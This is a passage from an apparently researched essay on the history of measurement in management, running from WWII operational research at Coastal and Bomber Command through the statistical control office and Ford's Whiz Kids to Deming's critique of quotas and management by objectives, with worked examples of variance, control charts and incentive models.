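In a thousand hours at 120 miles an hour, aircraft searching a strip five miles wide cover 600,000 square miles. If there is one surfaced U-boat in every 20,000 square miles, the crews should make 30 sightings. (Bernard Koopman developed a more general theory of search for the US Navy that later inspired RAND's fire models.) Gordon's method could increase the flying hours, but the Germans controlled how many U-boats were on the surface. Between May and early August 1943, anti-submarine patrols in and around the Bay of Biscay sank 28 U-boats. The Germans then ordered their boats to cross the bay submerged by day, which made extra flying hours worth much less. In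 October, 70 boats crossed and only one was lost.

### Rounds per aircraft destroyed

Before he joined Coastal Command, Blackett advised Anti-Aircraft Command, which defended British cities with guns. The command measured its shooting by the rounds fired per aircraft destroyed, which fell from about 20,000 at the start of the German bombing campaign in 1940 to about 4,000 by the following summer. HistoryNet attributes the whole fall to Blackett's statistical studies, but Blackett, quoted by the Naval Submarine League, said it came gradually "as methods and instruments improved".

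The instruments included gun-laying radar sets straight from the laboratory. Blackett's group worked out where to place the few sets available, designed simple plotting machines and improved data handling. Special schools trained the crews. An official despatch printed in The Gazette calls the group invaluable, but it gives similar praise to the young scientists who lived on the gun sites and helped the artillery officers with their radar. Nobody seems to have separated the effect of better advice from the effects of better equipment and practice.

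Blackett also had to check whether rounds fired per aircraft shot down was a fair comparison between batteries. He later recalled that coastal batteries seemed to need fewer rounds than inland ones, and that his group looked for a reason in their equipment, training and targets. The difference arose because the command disallowed an inland battery's claim if nobody found the wreck, but could not check claims for aircraft that came down in the sea. Coastal batteries therefore kept claims that inland batteries would have lost.

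A battery that fires 40,000 rounds and destroys five aircraft has used 8,000 rounds for each. If it believes it has destroyed ten, its recorded figure falls to 4,000, although its shooting is no better. Gunners could make this mistake honestly, because at night an aircraft diving out of sight can easily look like a kill. The coastal batteries' good figures came from an error of this kind in the records, so they were not a reason to copy those batteries' methods.

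### Bomber Command

The best-known scientific dispute of the bombing war involved conflicting calculations. In March 1942 the physicist Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, sent Churchill a short note on what the planned bomber force could do to Germany. From a study of bomb damage in British towns, he estimated that a ton of bombs dropped on a built-up area destroyed 20 to 40 houses and made 100 to 200 people homeless. He expected each bomber to drop about 40 tons before it was lost, and the factories to supply about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half of those bombs fell on the 58 largest German towns, where about 22 million people lived, they would make 20 to 40 million people homeless.

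According to C. P. Snow's later account in *Science and Government*, Henry Tizard, a senior government scientist, thought Cherwell's estimate of houses destroyed was about five times too high, and Blackett, working separately, thought it was six times too high. An error of that size is easy to make, because Cherwell multiplied the damage per ton, the tons per bomber, the number of bombers and the share of bombs on target. If each number is 50 per cent too high, the answer is about five times too high.

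Cherwell was not hostile to evidence. In 1941 a civil servant, D. M. Butt, studied photographs from night raids for him and found that only one in three crews who believed they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. The dispute probably changed little, because the Air Ministry had directed Bomber Command to attack German cities six weeks before Cherwell's note. McCue similarly argues that Blackett's analyses had little effect when he tried to get heavy bombers moved to the war against the U-boats, a question that involved rivalries between services and between allies.

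Freeman Dyson joined Bomber Command's operational research section in July 1943, aged 19. The section did some good work, including Dyson's estimate of the risk of collision. Crews feared colliding at night and tended to stray from the dense stream of bombers, although they were safer from German fighters inside it. *A Failure of Intelligence* (Dyson, 2006) explains how he made the estimate. He found seven non-fatal collisions between heavy bombers over Germany. Training flights over England had three fatal collisions for every non-fatal one, so he assumed 21 fatal collisions over Germany. At two aircraft each, that made 42 bombers lost in about 60,000 sorties, or 0.07 per cent. Bomber Command was losing about 5 per cent of its aircraft on a typical operation, mostly to fighters.

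Dyson then compared experienced and inexperienced crews on the same operations and found that experience made no difference to their losses. Only about a quarter of crews survived a tour of 30 operations. Bomber Command had told them that experience improved their chances, and it never accepted Dyson's result.

From this and other evidence, Dyson and his superior, Reuben Smeed, concluded that the gun turrets were useless, since gunners rarely saw the fighter that shot them down. They proposed removing two turrets from each bomber and cutting the crew from seven to five, which they thought would make the aircraft 50 miles an hour faster. Bomber Command did not adopt the proposal. Dyson blames Basil Dickins, the head of the section, for never having the courage to press it on the command's leader, Sir Arthur Harris.

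Dyson believed that the change might have saved thousands of men, but nobody tried it. Some of his evidence was weaker than he suggests. Smeed interviewed airmen who had been shot down and escaped, and most said that they had never seen a fighter. Crews whose gunners saw a fighter in time were more likely to get home, so they were less likely to be in his sample. It is hard to dispute, though, that smaller crews would have meant fewer men shot down, even if the lighter bombers were no harder to hit. If Bomber Command lost 50 aircraft, 250 men would have gone down in crews of five, compared with 350 in crews of seven.

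The section also failed to discover that German fighters had upward-firing guns, which let them attack from below without being seen. Dyson thought his own finding that veterans died as often as novices should have been a clue, because it meant the crews were probably facing an attack against which skill didn't help.

### Why the advice worked at Coastal Command

Coastal Command and its analysts agreed that the aim of an attack was to sink the U-boat. Bomber Command had no comparable result by which to judge a raid. Destroying houses, stopping factories and breaking morale were different objectives, and a calculation about houses could not show whether destroying them would achieve the other two. Coastal Command lost its advantage when the question widened to how aircraft should be allocated. Williams and Blackett argued for an offensive in the Bay of Biscay, but others wanted the aircraft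 for convoys or for bombing Germany. Air Marshal John Slessor, who took over Coastal Command in 1943, strengthened the Biscay patrols without taking aircraft from either of the other uses. He later complained that nobody could forecast the result of a battle "by doing sums". McCue judges that the analysts' predictions about the bay were more right than wrong, but they overestimated how well crews would find U-boats at night.

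Repetition also mattered. Morse and Kimball considered it the feature that makes an operation open to scientific study. Williams had two years of attacks to compare, whereas Cherwell was forecasting a campaign on a scale no air force had yet attempted. But repetition was not enough by itself. Bomber Command flew tens of thousands of sorties, but the men who could have told it most about the German fighters were usually dead or in prison camps. Coastal Command had better feedback. Its crews photographed about two-thirds of their attacks in the summer of 1943, and although only about a quarter of the attacks gave pictures the section could measure properly, those were enough to show where the charges were falling.

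Analysts needed to be near the people whose work they studied. Dyson and his colleagues spent most of the war in offices at headquarters, because Bomber Command disliked civilians wandering around its squadrons. Sebastian Pease, the expert on a navigation system that only a few aircraft carried, was an exception. He spent most of his time with the squadrons, made sure crews knew how to use it, and helped plan a decoy operation that drew German attention away from the Normandy landings.

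Blackett believed that analysts also had to be free to find their own problems, and said that the really vital ones had come from the research groups rather than from the officers they served. But Coastal Command asked for the work on flying hours, and Morse and Kimball state that the authority in charge of convoys requested the study of convoy size. That may be compatible with Blackett's claim if he began with a routine question about escorts and changed it once he saw the figures. It seems to have helped that analysts could change the question, whoever had asked it first.

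Both commands left the final decision to the commander, so that cannot explain why one did better than the other. Morse and Kimball thought this division of labour necessary because a commander has to weigh morale, politics and tradition as well as the numbers. But it works only if the adviser is free to say unwelcome things. Blackett had a secure academic career and could threaten to resign, and the admirals respected his naval past. Dickins was a civil servant whose career depended on Harris, and Dyson says that Dickins gave Harris "information rather than advice".

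William Thomas, a historian of science, distrusts stories in which clever scientists defeat stubborn officers or are ignored by them. Reviews in History's *Rational Action*, a review of his 2015 book with his reply, describes his alternative account, citing Blackett's 1941 argument that military officers, not scientists, should define what counted as a more rational decision. Tizard told a parliamentary committee in 1942 that scientists who worked with officers soon realized how much they had to learn from them. Thomas adds that operational researchers neither sought nor received unquestioned authority. In an earlier paper, he found that Blackett and Morse both saw science as creative work that relied on individual skill and judgement.

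Much of what happened at Coastal Command fits his view. Before the section began its work on camouflage, one of the command's groups had asked to repaint its aircraft a lighter colour to make them harder to see from a U-boat. Some squadrons doubted the official theory that radar found more U-boats the higher an aircraft flew, and the section's figures supported their doubts. Even at Bomber Command, where crews had been switching off a tail-mounted warning radar because of its false alarms, Dyson tested the radar and found no sign that it saved lives. His account of the turrets also differs from the usual story of ignored experts, because he says nobody had seriously put the case to Harris.

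In Thomas's account, the analysts had a smaller but still real role. A pilot might attack a U-boat only once or twice in his career, and each time he relied on his own impression of where his depth charges had fallen. Only someone who compared hundreds of attacks could discover that experienced crews were all missing in the same direction.

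## What did the Army Air Forces' statisticians change at Ford?

In 1946 ten veterans of the Army Air Forces' Office of Statistical Control joined Ford, which had no accurate figures for what its cars cost to make. They introduced budgets, cash forecasts and separate profit figures for its departments. They had learned to use standard reports to manage during the war, when their office kept count of the air force's planes, crews and spare parts.

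### One set of figures for an air force

Before March 1942, no one centrally controlled the air arm's statistics. Several offices kept their own records, and Acomb (1952) found in *Statistical Control in the Army Air Forces* that their forms varied too much for the data to be widely useful. If one base counts a bomber waiting for an engine as ready and another counts it as out of service, a general can't tell from their combined returns how many bombers can fly.

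General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, gave the problem to Colonel Byron Gates, who worked on it with Charles "Tex" Thornton, a young Texan officer. By mid-April, they had arranged for Harvard Business School to train cadets at $60 a man, according to Time's *Bomber Businessmen*. The Harvard Crimson (1943) describes an eight-week course in logistics, business methods and reporting, whose graduates went to air bases worldwide. Their standard reports covered personnel, training, housing, aircraft, equipment and combat. By the end of the war, the office had more than 18,000 people at 66 locations, according to *Personality and Politics* (Lewin, 2012), a US Air Force thesis on Robert McNamara and General Curtis LeMay.

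Statistical officers worked for their local commanders, but their figures also went up a separate chain to Thornton and the senior leaders. Commanders therefore no longer controlled what headquarters knew about their units, and some commands opposed the new offices. McNamara, one of the statistical officers, complained that they had "no authority" to enforce their ideas. He and a colleague, Miles Mace, struggled to get even simple information about engine repairs, partly because neither was a mechanic.

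### Why bombers turned back

One of their first tasks in England was to explain why nearly 20 per cent of LeMay's bombers were aborting their missions. McNamara and Mace considered causes ranging from mechanical failure to illness and concluded that the main one was fear. Men were finding reasons not to go because about 4 per cent of the American bombers were lost on each mission, which gave a crew only a 36 per cent chance of completing 25 missions.

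LeMay announced that he would fly in the lead aircraft on every mission and court-martial anyone who did not fly over the target. Lewin reports that aborts fell rapidly but gives no later rate, and the story comes partly from McNamara's recollections in the documentary *The Fog of War* (2003). It is still the clearest example of the statisticians' figures changing a commander's decision. The statisticians had to look beyond the reasons the crews gave, since a frightened pilot was more likely to report a rough engine than to admit fear. The order also created a risk that crews would take faulty aircraft over Germany, which would lower the abort rate and look like an improvement.

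### McNamara's work on the B-29

In early 1944 McNamara went to Kansas, where the Army Air Forces were preparing their new long-range bomber, the B-29, for the war against Japan. He reported in February that, under existing plans for modifications and engines, the first wing would not have its 137 aircraft ready by 15 March and might not have them by 21 April. A second report described how much flying time and practice with formations, instruments and weapons the crews were losing because of the delay. Both reports compared plans with actual counts, as statistical control usually did.

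He then followed the bombers to India. They attacked Japan from airfields in China, and all the fuel for those airfields had to be flown over the Himalayas. Lewin reports that McNamara found 28 gallons were used for each gallon delivered. The bombers' command spent about six-sevenths of its flying hours carrying its own supplies. In the film, as Isegoria's *LeMay was focused on only one thing* (2024) transcribes it, McNamara called the scheme "an insane operation". His figures did not reduce the waste, which ended when the Joint Chiefs of Staff moved the bombers to the Mariana Islands, after American commanders in China had complained that the B-29s were consuming supplies their own forces needed.

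LeMay took over the bombers in the Marianas in January 1945. That month McNamara reported that strong winds at high altitude were scattering the bombs and forcing many aircraft to attack secondary targets. He concluded that even at full strength, the B-29s would do little damage for the effort unless something changed. The Japanese meteorologist Wasaburo Oishi had measured the jet stream in the 1920s, though Lewin credits McNamara with discovering it.

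In March LeMay switched to dropping incendiary bombs from as low as 5,000 feet. Lewin thinks McNamara's report must have been one of LeMay's main reasons, but admits that we may never know how LeMay weighed it against others, such as how easily Japanese cities burned and how few fighters defended them. The raids burned almost 70 cities. Comparing destruction with effort leaves out the people killed, and McNamara said many years later that he and LeMay had been "behaving as war criminals".

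### How this differed from operations research

The Eighth Air Force, the American bomber force in England, used both statistical control, to keep headquarters informed of what was happening, and operations research, to test how an operation worked. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Operations Analysis in the Eighth Air Force*, nobody was collecting the data needed to measure how accurately crews bombed by sight when the operations analysts arrived in October 1942. The analysts worked out how to collect the data and calculate accuracy from it, then compared groups to find the methods that put the most bombs on target.

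A statistical officer could have reported every week how many bombers flew and how many tons of bombs they dropped without learning whether the bombs hit anything. But his forms came from every base, so headquarters could see where engines were piling up and where crews were short of them. McNamara's work on aborts and high winds crossed into operations research because he was looking for causes. Most of the office's work was more routine, and a large company could copy that part most easily.

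### The company they found

Thornton saw the resemblance and sent a telegram offering his team's services to Henry Ford II, who had taken over his grandfather's company in 1945. Ford hired them. McNamara would have preferred to return to Harvard, but he and his wife had both caught polio, and Ford offered him at least $10,000 a year compared with Harvard's $4,000.

*Whiz Kids*, Ford's own account of the group, describes an accounting department that estimated expenses by weighing or measuring sacks of invoices. The company had no balance sheet, and the bank's slips were the only reliable clues to its finances. Engineering, purchasing and manufacturing each kept a separate production schedule. Ford's managers had relied on informal routines and personal loyalty. Its shop supervisors, who had rejected Taylor-style efficiency systems, knew production intimately, but Henry Ford II could not use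 that knowledge to find out which parts of the company were losing money.

McNamara found that Ford had lost $60 million in the first eight months of 1946. The company expected to reduce that loss to $17 million by the end of the year. McNamara prepared the first financial review with Ed Lundy and Arjay Miller, two others from the group. By Lewin's account, the group also introduced Ford's first company-wide production schedule, cash forecast, capital budget and organization chart.

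### Budgets and profit centres

A budget lets head office compare what a plant spent with what it had planned to spend. Accountants call the difference a *variance*. Suppose that a plant plans to use 500 tons of steel at $100 a ton, a total of $50,000, but uses 480 tons at $112.50 and spends $54,000. Its variance is $4,000 over budget, which looks like poor management. Splitting the variance gives a fairer picture:

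- price: 480 × ($112.50 − $100) = $6,000 over
- quantity: (480 − 500) × $100 = $2,000 under

The plant saved steel, but the price rose. A report like this helps managers find out what went wrong. The report is easier to abuse when they judge a plant by the total, because the plant's manager can also come in under budget by putting off repairs or buying steel that rusts sooner.

McNamara went further and made departments such as manufacturing, marketing and purchasing into *profit centres*, each with its own profit-and-loss account. A department that sells nothing to outsiders needs an internal price before it can show a profit. If an engine costs $200 to make and the assembly plant pays $220 for it, the engine plant makes $20. At a price of $190, it loses $10 on the same work. Whoever sets the internal price therefore has a good deal of power over which managers look successful. McNamara's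 staff also calculated what Ford "ought to pay" for its purchases rather than simply accepting the market price.

The model for this was older than the war. At Harvard, McNamara had studied how du Pont judged its operations by their *return on investment*, the profit divided by the money tied up in earning it, and how General Motors had built a similar system. The measure lets head office compare a foundry with a sales division, but it can also discourage a manager from making a worthwhile investment. For example, a plant with $10 million of assets and a yearly profit of $1 million has a return of 10 per cent. New presses would cost $2 million and add $150,000 a year to profit after wear and tear. If Ford could borrow at 5 per cent, the interest would be $100,000 and the company would gain $50,000 a year. But the plant's return would fall to 9.6 per cent, because it would earn $1.15 million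 on $12 million of assets. A manager whose promotion depended on the return would keep the old presses, and his return would rise as their value in the accounts fell.

According to Lewin, McNamara replaced longtime staff in his department with young outsiders because he believed a manager could assess how a company made its product without necessarily understanding the product. That made it harder for anyone in the department to notice when a figure no longer made sense. Subordinates at Ford found his rapid questioning intimidating, and by the end many were afraid to contradict him. One called him among the brightest men he had known and "one of the poorest managers of people".

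### What Ford gained

Ford returned to profit after 1946, and the new controls probably helped, since it is hard for a company to cut costs without knowing what they add up to. But the war had stopped civilian car production, and for several years afterward Americans bought almost any new car they could get. Henry Ford II had also hired Ernest Breech, a former General Motors executive, who brought experienced managers with him. No comparison separates the Whiz Kids' contribution from Breech's or from the effect of the demand for cars.

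McNamara became controller in 1949, vice president for all cars and trucks in 1957 and president in 1960, according to Time's *Defense*. By the late 1950s Ford had outsold Chevrolet for the first time since the early days of the Model A. Chevrolet was only one division of General Motors, which still sold far more cars than Ford overall, so Lewin goes too far in taking this to mean that Ford was outpacing every other car maker. McNamara also backed the Falcon, a plain, economical small car that Ford launched in 1959 and that sold well. This complicates Yankelovich's complaint that Ford had discarded his findings about what small cars meant to people.

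McNamara sometimes went beyond the accounts and tested a decision with an experiment, much as Cecil Gordon had in his trial with 502 Squadron. When he wanted to know whether advertising sold cars, his staff put a Ford advertisement in only half the copies of an issue of *Reader's Digest* and compared sales in the areas that received each version. More people bought Fords where the advertisement had appeared.

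McNamara's campaign for safer cars is the strongest evidence against the idea that he cared only about figures on the balance sheet. Ford offered seat belts and padded dashboards as options on its 1956 models. Other Detroit executives believed that safety did not sell, and Chevrolet's chief engineer, Ed Cole, thought McNamara's objections to racing advertisements were ridiculous. By Lewin's account, Ford sold the equipment below cost, and it needed a thousand seat-belt buckles a day when it had expected to need fifty a month. McNamara had numbers to support him here too, since crash researchers at Cornell University had been studying the injuries, and he used figures about deaths to counter figures about profit.

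Later writers disagree about the group's long-term effect on Ford. IndustryWeek's *When Finance Runs the Factory* blames the group's financial measures for Ford's decline and for the loss of the manufacturing methods that had made it great. Baudin (2014) calls this a misleading shortcut, because Ford had lost its lead to General Motors in the 1920s under the first Henry Ford, who distrusted management systems of this kind. Baudin is right about the dates, so Ford was no longer leading the industry when the Whiz Kids arrived, though they may still have harmed the company later.

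### Hayes and Abernathy

In 1980, Robert Hayes and William Abernathy of Harvard Business School made a similar charge against American industry as a whole in "Managing Our Way to Economic Decline", published in the *Harvard Business Review*. According to a summary by the accounting professor James Martin, they noted that manufacturing productivity grew by 2.8 per cent a year in the United States between about 1960 and 1978, compared with 5.4 per cent in Germany and 8.2 per cent in Japan. Over eighteen years, those rates raise output per hour by about 64, 158 and 313 per cent respectively.

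Hayes and Abernathy blamed managers for American companies' underinvestment in new technology. Arun (2008), in *Managing Our Way to Economic Decline*, quotes a summary of the habits they criticized. Managers exercised control through profit centres and short-term measures such as return on investment, which Hayes and Abernathy called "managerial remote control". They also treated their businesses as a portfolio of investments that had to pay back quickly, and preferred products that were easy to make and market. By 1991, The American Prospect's *New Industrial Culture* described broad agreement among academics and consultants since Hayes and Abernathy's work.

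The example of the presses shows how such a system can deprive a factory of investment, but not how often it did. Du Pont and General Motors had used return on investment during their most successful decades, so the measure alone cannot be enough to cause decline. Germany and Japan also had more room to grow in 1960, because their factories could still adopt methods that American firms already used.

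Managers may also have had a good reason to favour quick returns. A profit of $1 million ten years from now is worth about $614,000 today to a firm that pays 5 per cent for its capital, but only $386,000 to one that pays 10 per cent. Economists argued throughout the 1980s about whether American firms paid more for capital than Japanese ones. If they did, an American manager could turn down a project that a Japanese manager would accept, even if both planned equally far ahead.

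Against the Current's *The Deep Roots of U.S. Economic Decline* puts more weight on investors who moved money into finance and overseas production during a worldwide economic crisis. That shift might explain why America fell behind, but the crisis alone cannot, because it affected every country. Productivity then recovered, growing 3.6 per cent a year in American manufacturing during the 1980s according to The American Prospect, which adds that economists had never settled why it had slowed. American companies had not abandoned profit centres by then, although some may have used them more carefully after the criticism.

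Helper and Henderson (2014), in *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors*, offer an explanation that depends less on how far ahead managers looked. They argue that General Motors struggled to build *relational contracts*, the informal understandings that let a company and its workers or suppliers cooperate on things no written contract can specify. A supplier who expects fair treatment may spend his own money on improving a part. If the purchasing department then uses his lower costs to demand a lower price, it will report a saving, but he will learn not to invest in such improvements again. Taylor had described machinists who learned the same lesson from cuts in their piece rates.

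## Why did Deming oppose numerical quotas and management by objectives?

W. Edwards Deming (1900–1993) thought that most of the difference between good and bad results at work comes from the process, which only managers can change, so a quota pressures people who can do little to improve the results. Deming was an American statistician who began lecturing Japanese engineers and executives on quality control in 1950. Few American managers had heard of him until about 1980, when they were losing customers to Japan. Ford, where the Whiz Kids had taught managers to watch financial results, hired him as a consultant in 1981. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), he urged managers to abolish numerical quotas on the factory floor and to give up management by objectives, in which a company agrees on targets with each manager and judges the manager by them.

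### Two kinds of variation

No process gives exactly the same result twice. A lathe turns shafts that differ by a few thousandths of an inch because the steel varies, the workshop warms up and the bearings have some play. These are *common causes*, which are always present in the process. A chipped cutting tool is a *special cause*. The operator can replace the tool, but reducing the everyday variation takes a better lathe or more uniform steel, and he can't order either.

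The physicist Walter Shewhart drew this distinction in the 1920s at Western Electric, which made equipment for the Bell telephone system. The University of Alberta's *The Funnel Experiment* describes two mistakes that managers make without it. They look for a special cause when nothing unusual has happened, or they put a real change down to chance. Shewhart's control chart, which dates from 1924, helps with both. It plots results in order around a line at their average, with limits that are usually three standard deviations above and below (the standard deviation is a measure of typical spread). If a share p of items is defective on average, the limits for the number of defects in a batch of n items are

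n × p ± 3 × √(n × p × (1 − p))

A result outside the limits deserves an investigation, but results inside them don't each need an explanation. Setting the limits at three standard deviations, rather than two, reduces false alarms but lets more special causes go unnoticed. If a process is stable and its results follow a bell curve, a run of 24 results has about a 6 per cent chance of including a false alarm with limits at three standard deviations, and about a two in three chance with limits at two. Olsen (2007), in *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited*, describes a class in which students count the red sweets in a bag as defects and three of them unknowingly get larger bags. On the chart from one class in 2003, only one of the three stood out.

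Managers often react to figures without calculating such limits. In *The Experiment on Red Beads*, Neave (2021) invents ten months of sales for a new product, in thousands: 13, 19, 18, 14, 16, 12, 21, 18, 17 and 22. His managers restore the advertising when sales fall, cut it when they recover, and congratulate themselves on the result. The average is 17, and the limits, calculated by a standard method from the month-to-month changes, are about 7 and 27. All ten months fall inside them, so the managers have no good evidence that their advertising had any effect.

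### The red beads

In Deming's best-known demonstration, members of his audience played factory workers. According to Martin, the equipment was a box of 3,200 white and 800 red wooden beads and a paddle with 50 hollows. Each of six "willing workers" dipped the paddle into the box once for each day of production. The customer would not accept red beads, so the standard was 50 white beads. Deming played the foreman, who trained the workers, praised those who drew few red beads and scolded those who drew many.

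A fifth of the beads were red, so a worker would draw ten on average. The chance of drawing none was less than one in 70,000. The formula gives limits of 1.5 and 18.5, so any count from 2 to 18 red beads was ordinary. On a typical day, the best and worst of the six workers would differ by about seven beads even though they all worked the same way.

The foreman could also easily learn the wrong lesson from his own methods. A worker praised for drawing four red beads would draw about ten the next day, on average, and so would a worker scolded for drawing 16. It would look to the foreman as though praise made people careless and scolding improved them.

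Because Deming set up the experiment so that skill could not matter, it shows how easily managers mistake luck for merit, but not how much of the variation in a real factory is luck. *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation* reports that Deming estimated that 94 per cent of problems were management's responsibility. Neave (2022), in *Targets, Appraisals, Performance Indicators, Quotas, Specifications, Pay for Performance, Financial Incentives*, mentions 85 and 98 per cent as other suggested figures. These look like judgements from experience, and the true share must vary a great deal between kinds of work.

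### The funnel

Deming's other demonstration was about managers who respond to every bad result. An operator drops marbles through a funnel aimed at a target, and chance scatters them around it. The best policy is to leave the funnel alone, but the operator is tempted to correct each miss by moving the funnel the same distance the other way. If a marble lands three inches to the left, the operator moves the funnel three inches to the right.

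Suppose the funnel is at position f, measured from the target, and chance adds an error e₁ to this drop and e₂ to the next. The two errors are independent, and each has variance σ² (the square of its standard deviation).

New funnel position = f − (f + e₁) = −e₁

Next miss = e₂ − e₁, which has variance σ² + σ² = 2σ²

Correcting every miss therefore doubles the variance, because each marble's miss includes the last one's error as well as its own. The University of Alberta reproduces a run of 15 drops from Deming's later book *The New Economics*. The squared misses add up to 114 with the funnel fixed and 310 with a correction after each drop. The second total is more than double the first because the errors in that short run happened to alternate between left and right. Other policies are worse in the long run. If the operator places the funnel over the spot where the last marble landed, the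 marbles eventually drift far from the target. The University of Alberta compares this to on-the-job training, where each new worker may learn from the last and pick up his mistakes.

The proof depends on the errors being independent. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that they often aren't in continuous industries such as chemicals, where engineers have used active control with excellent results for decades. If a reactor is slowly cooling, a low temperature now makes another likely a minute later. When successive errors have a correlation of r, the variance after a full correction is 2σ² × (1 − r), so correcting reduces the variance if r is above one half. Deming's advice to leave a process alone is therefore sound only once someone has checked that the process isn't drifting.

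### Why a quota leaves the process unchanged

If the foreman allowed each worker 20 red beads a day, nearly everyone would comply without doing anything differently. If he allowed only five, a worker would comply by luck about one day in 20. To meet that limit more often, she would have to pick out red beads by hand or persuade the inspectors to miscount. The honest way to get fewer red beads is to buy a better mixture, but the workers don't buy the beads.

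Deming argued more generally that a stable process can deliver only what it is capable of, so a target within its reach is unnecessary and one beyond its reach will not be met honestly. *Out of the Crisis by Edwards Deming* (2019), a reader's notes on the book, also records his complaint that quotas are incompatible with continual improvement. An easy quota can limit output. Deming had seen factory workers finish their quota and then stand around for the last hour or two of the day, waiting for the whistle.

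Curious Cat's *Deming on Management* recounts the view of Brian Joiner, a statistician who worked with Deming, that people could get better figures by improving the system, distorting the system or distorting the data. A sales manager who is short of his quota in December can ship January's orders early, which distorts the system, or invent an order, which distorts the data. Both are quicker than finding new customers. Deming expected more such distortion where people feared for their jobs. The Deming Institute quotes him calling management by numerical goal "an attempt to manage without knowledge of what to do".

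According to Neave, Deming objected only to numbers used to decide reward or punishment. Neave distinguishes these from numbers that help people plan and from facts of life, such as the profit a firm must make to keep its bank from closing it down. Deming also accepted that people need goals for themselves.

Deming's argument is weaker where results depend on how hard people try. Workers in his red bead experiment could not draw fewer red beads by concentrating, but a worker who is holding back can produce more on the same machine. A target that the process can meet might then raise output.

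### What Drucker had proposed

Peter Drucker introduced management by objectives in *The Practice of Management* (1954), where he paired it with self-control. He wanted managers to help set the objectives of the unit they belonged to, propose their own, and judge their own performance. He wanted the measurements to go to the manager, not to his superior. Drucker's example was General Electric, whose travelling auditors studied each unit every year and gave their report to the manager who ran it.

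Drucker didn't rely on a single figure either. Levinson's *Management by Objectives A Critique* summarizes Drucker's view that a business needs objectives in every area on which its survival depends, including market standing, innovation and productivity. In Neave's terms, these were mostly numbers for guidance. But Levinson also attributes to Drucker the idea that a manager's authority rests on objective, measurable standards of performance. Once a company had written down such standards, a superior could easily use them in an annual appraisal.

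Many companies seem to have done so. *Management by Objectives* (Strauss, 1972) lists General Mills, Honeywell and others that had experimented with the method, which had also reached hospitals and school districts. Strauss warned that people who expect to be judged by their goals will set low ones or collect excuses. A manager who expects to sell 100 machines but proposes a target of 80 looks better at the end of the year than one who proposes 120 and sells 110. The company also doesn't learn how many machines the first manager really expects to sell. Deming wanted to abolish this use of goals, which Drucker's original scheme was intended to avoid.

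### What the evidence says

In 1991, Robert Rodgers and John Hunter reviewed 70 evaluations of management by objectives. A management textbook from OpenStax reports that productivity rose in 68 of them, with an average gain of over 40 per cent. The gain averaged 56 per cent where top managers were strongly committed to the programme, but only 6 per cent where they were not. These results are hard to reconcile with Deming's claim that targets leave a process unchanged, unless committed managers also improved the process. They may well have done so, since an executive who regularly discusses objectives with subordinates has a good chance of learning what is stopping them from achieving more.

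The quality of the studies is a bigger problem. *Studies in MBO Effectiveness* (Kondrasuk, 1981) analysed 185 studies and found that the better their design, the less they supported the method. The five well-controlled experiments tended to find it ineffective. Deming's red beads suggest one reason. If a company adopts a new programme after an unusually bad year, it will probably do better the next year anyway, like the worker who drew 16 red beads. Comparing the two years would make the programme look responsible for the recovery. Collecting 70 such comparisons would not remove the error, because they would all tend to err in the same direction.

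Research on goals for individual tasks is much stronger. From the 1960s the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham argued that people do more with a difficult goal than an easy one, and more with a specific, difficult goal than when told to do their best. Mento, Steel and Karren (1987), in *A Meta-Analytic Study of the Effects of Goal Setting on Task Performance*, combined 70 studies of goal difficulty with more than 7,000 participants. They found an average difference of 0.58 standard deviations between difficult and easy goals, which would put a typical person with a difficult goal ahead of about 72 per cent of people with easy ones. An earlier analysis of field experiments, which they also report, found a median gain of 16 per cent from goals alone and 46 per cent from goals combined with incentives. Most of these studies were published, and journals are less likely to print a study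 that finds no effect, so the true effects may be somewhat smaller.

One of Latham's field studies is particularly awkward for Deming. In the 1970s, drivers of logging trucks were loading them to about 60 per cent of the legal weight. Latham and a colleague gave the drivers a goal of 94 per cent and promised neither reward nor punishment. Within months the average load was above 90 per cent. The trucks could always have carried that much, so the goal was within the reach of the process, but setting it still made a difference. However, Neave would class it as a number for guidance, the kind Deming accepted.

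In 2009 Lisa Ordóñez and three colleagues argued in "Goals Gone Wild" that researchers had underestimated the harm goals do. In the early 1990s the retailer Sears set its car-repair staff a sales target of $147 an hour, and staff charged customers for unnecessary repairs. Ordóñez and her colleagues thought goals could also encourage excessive risks and make people neglect whatever the goal left out. Locke and Latham replied the same year that their critics had relied on anecdotes and that goal-setting researchers had already identified many of the pitfalls. A case like Sears cannot show how often goals cause harm, but the critics also had some experimental evidence. In a 2004 study by Ordóñez and two others, people made words from sets of letters and marked their own work. They overstated their scores more often when they had a specific goal, especially if they had narrowly missed it.

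### A job with two tasks

A 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom helps explain why both sides could find evidence. It describes a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Deming had described such a job in *Out of the Crisis*. An airline clerk had to answer 25 calls an hour but also be courteous and never rush a caller, although her computer was slow and sometimes returned no information.

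Suppose a clerk like her divides her day between answering calls, which the airline counts, and fixing booking mistakes, which it doesn't. An hour of calls is worth $20 to the airline. The first two hours she spends fixing mistakes each day are worth $50 an hour, because they keep customers from leaving, and further hours are worth nothing. The clerk is content to work eight hours for a fixed wage and will divide them as her manager asks. A bonus of $5 an hour would persuade her to work a ninth hour but not a tenth.

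| Pay | Hours on calls | Hours on mistakes | Value to the airline before wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 6 | 2 | $220 |
| Fixed wage plus $5 an hour for calls | 9 | 0 | $180 |
| Fixed wage plus $5 an hour for either task | 7 | 2 | $240 |

When the bonus applies only to calls, every hour the clerk spends on mistakes costs her $5, so she stops. Her calls rise by half, but the value of her work falls by 18 per cent. A manager who saw only the call count would think the bonus had worked. A software developer whose employer counts lines of code has a similar reason to skip testing.

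A bonus for both tasks would do better than the fixed wage, but the airline can't pay one because it can't measure the time she spends on mistakes. If b₁ is the bonus for an hour of calls and b₂ the bonus for an hour on mistakes, she will follow her manager's instructions only when b₁ = b₂. Since b₂ has to be zero, the airline does best in this example by setting b₁ to zero too. In practice the two tasks might not compete so directly for her time, and then a small bonus for calls could be worthwhile.

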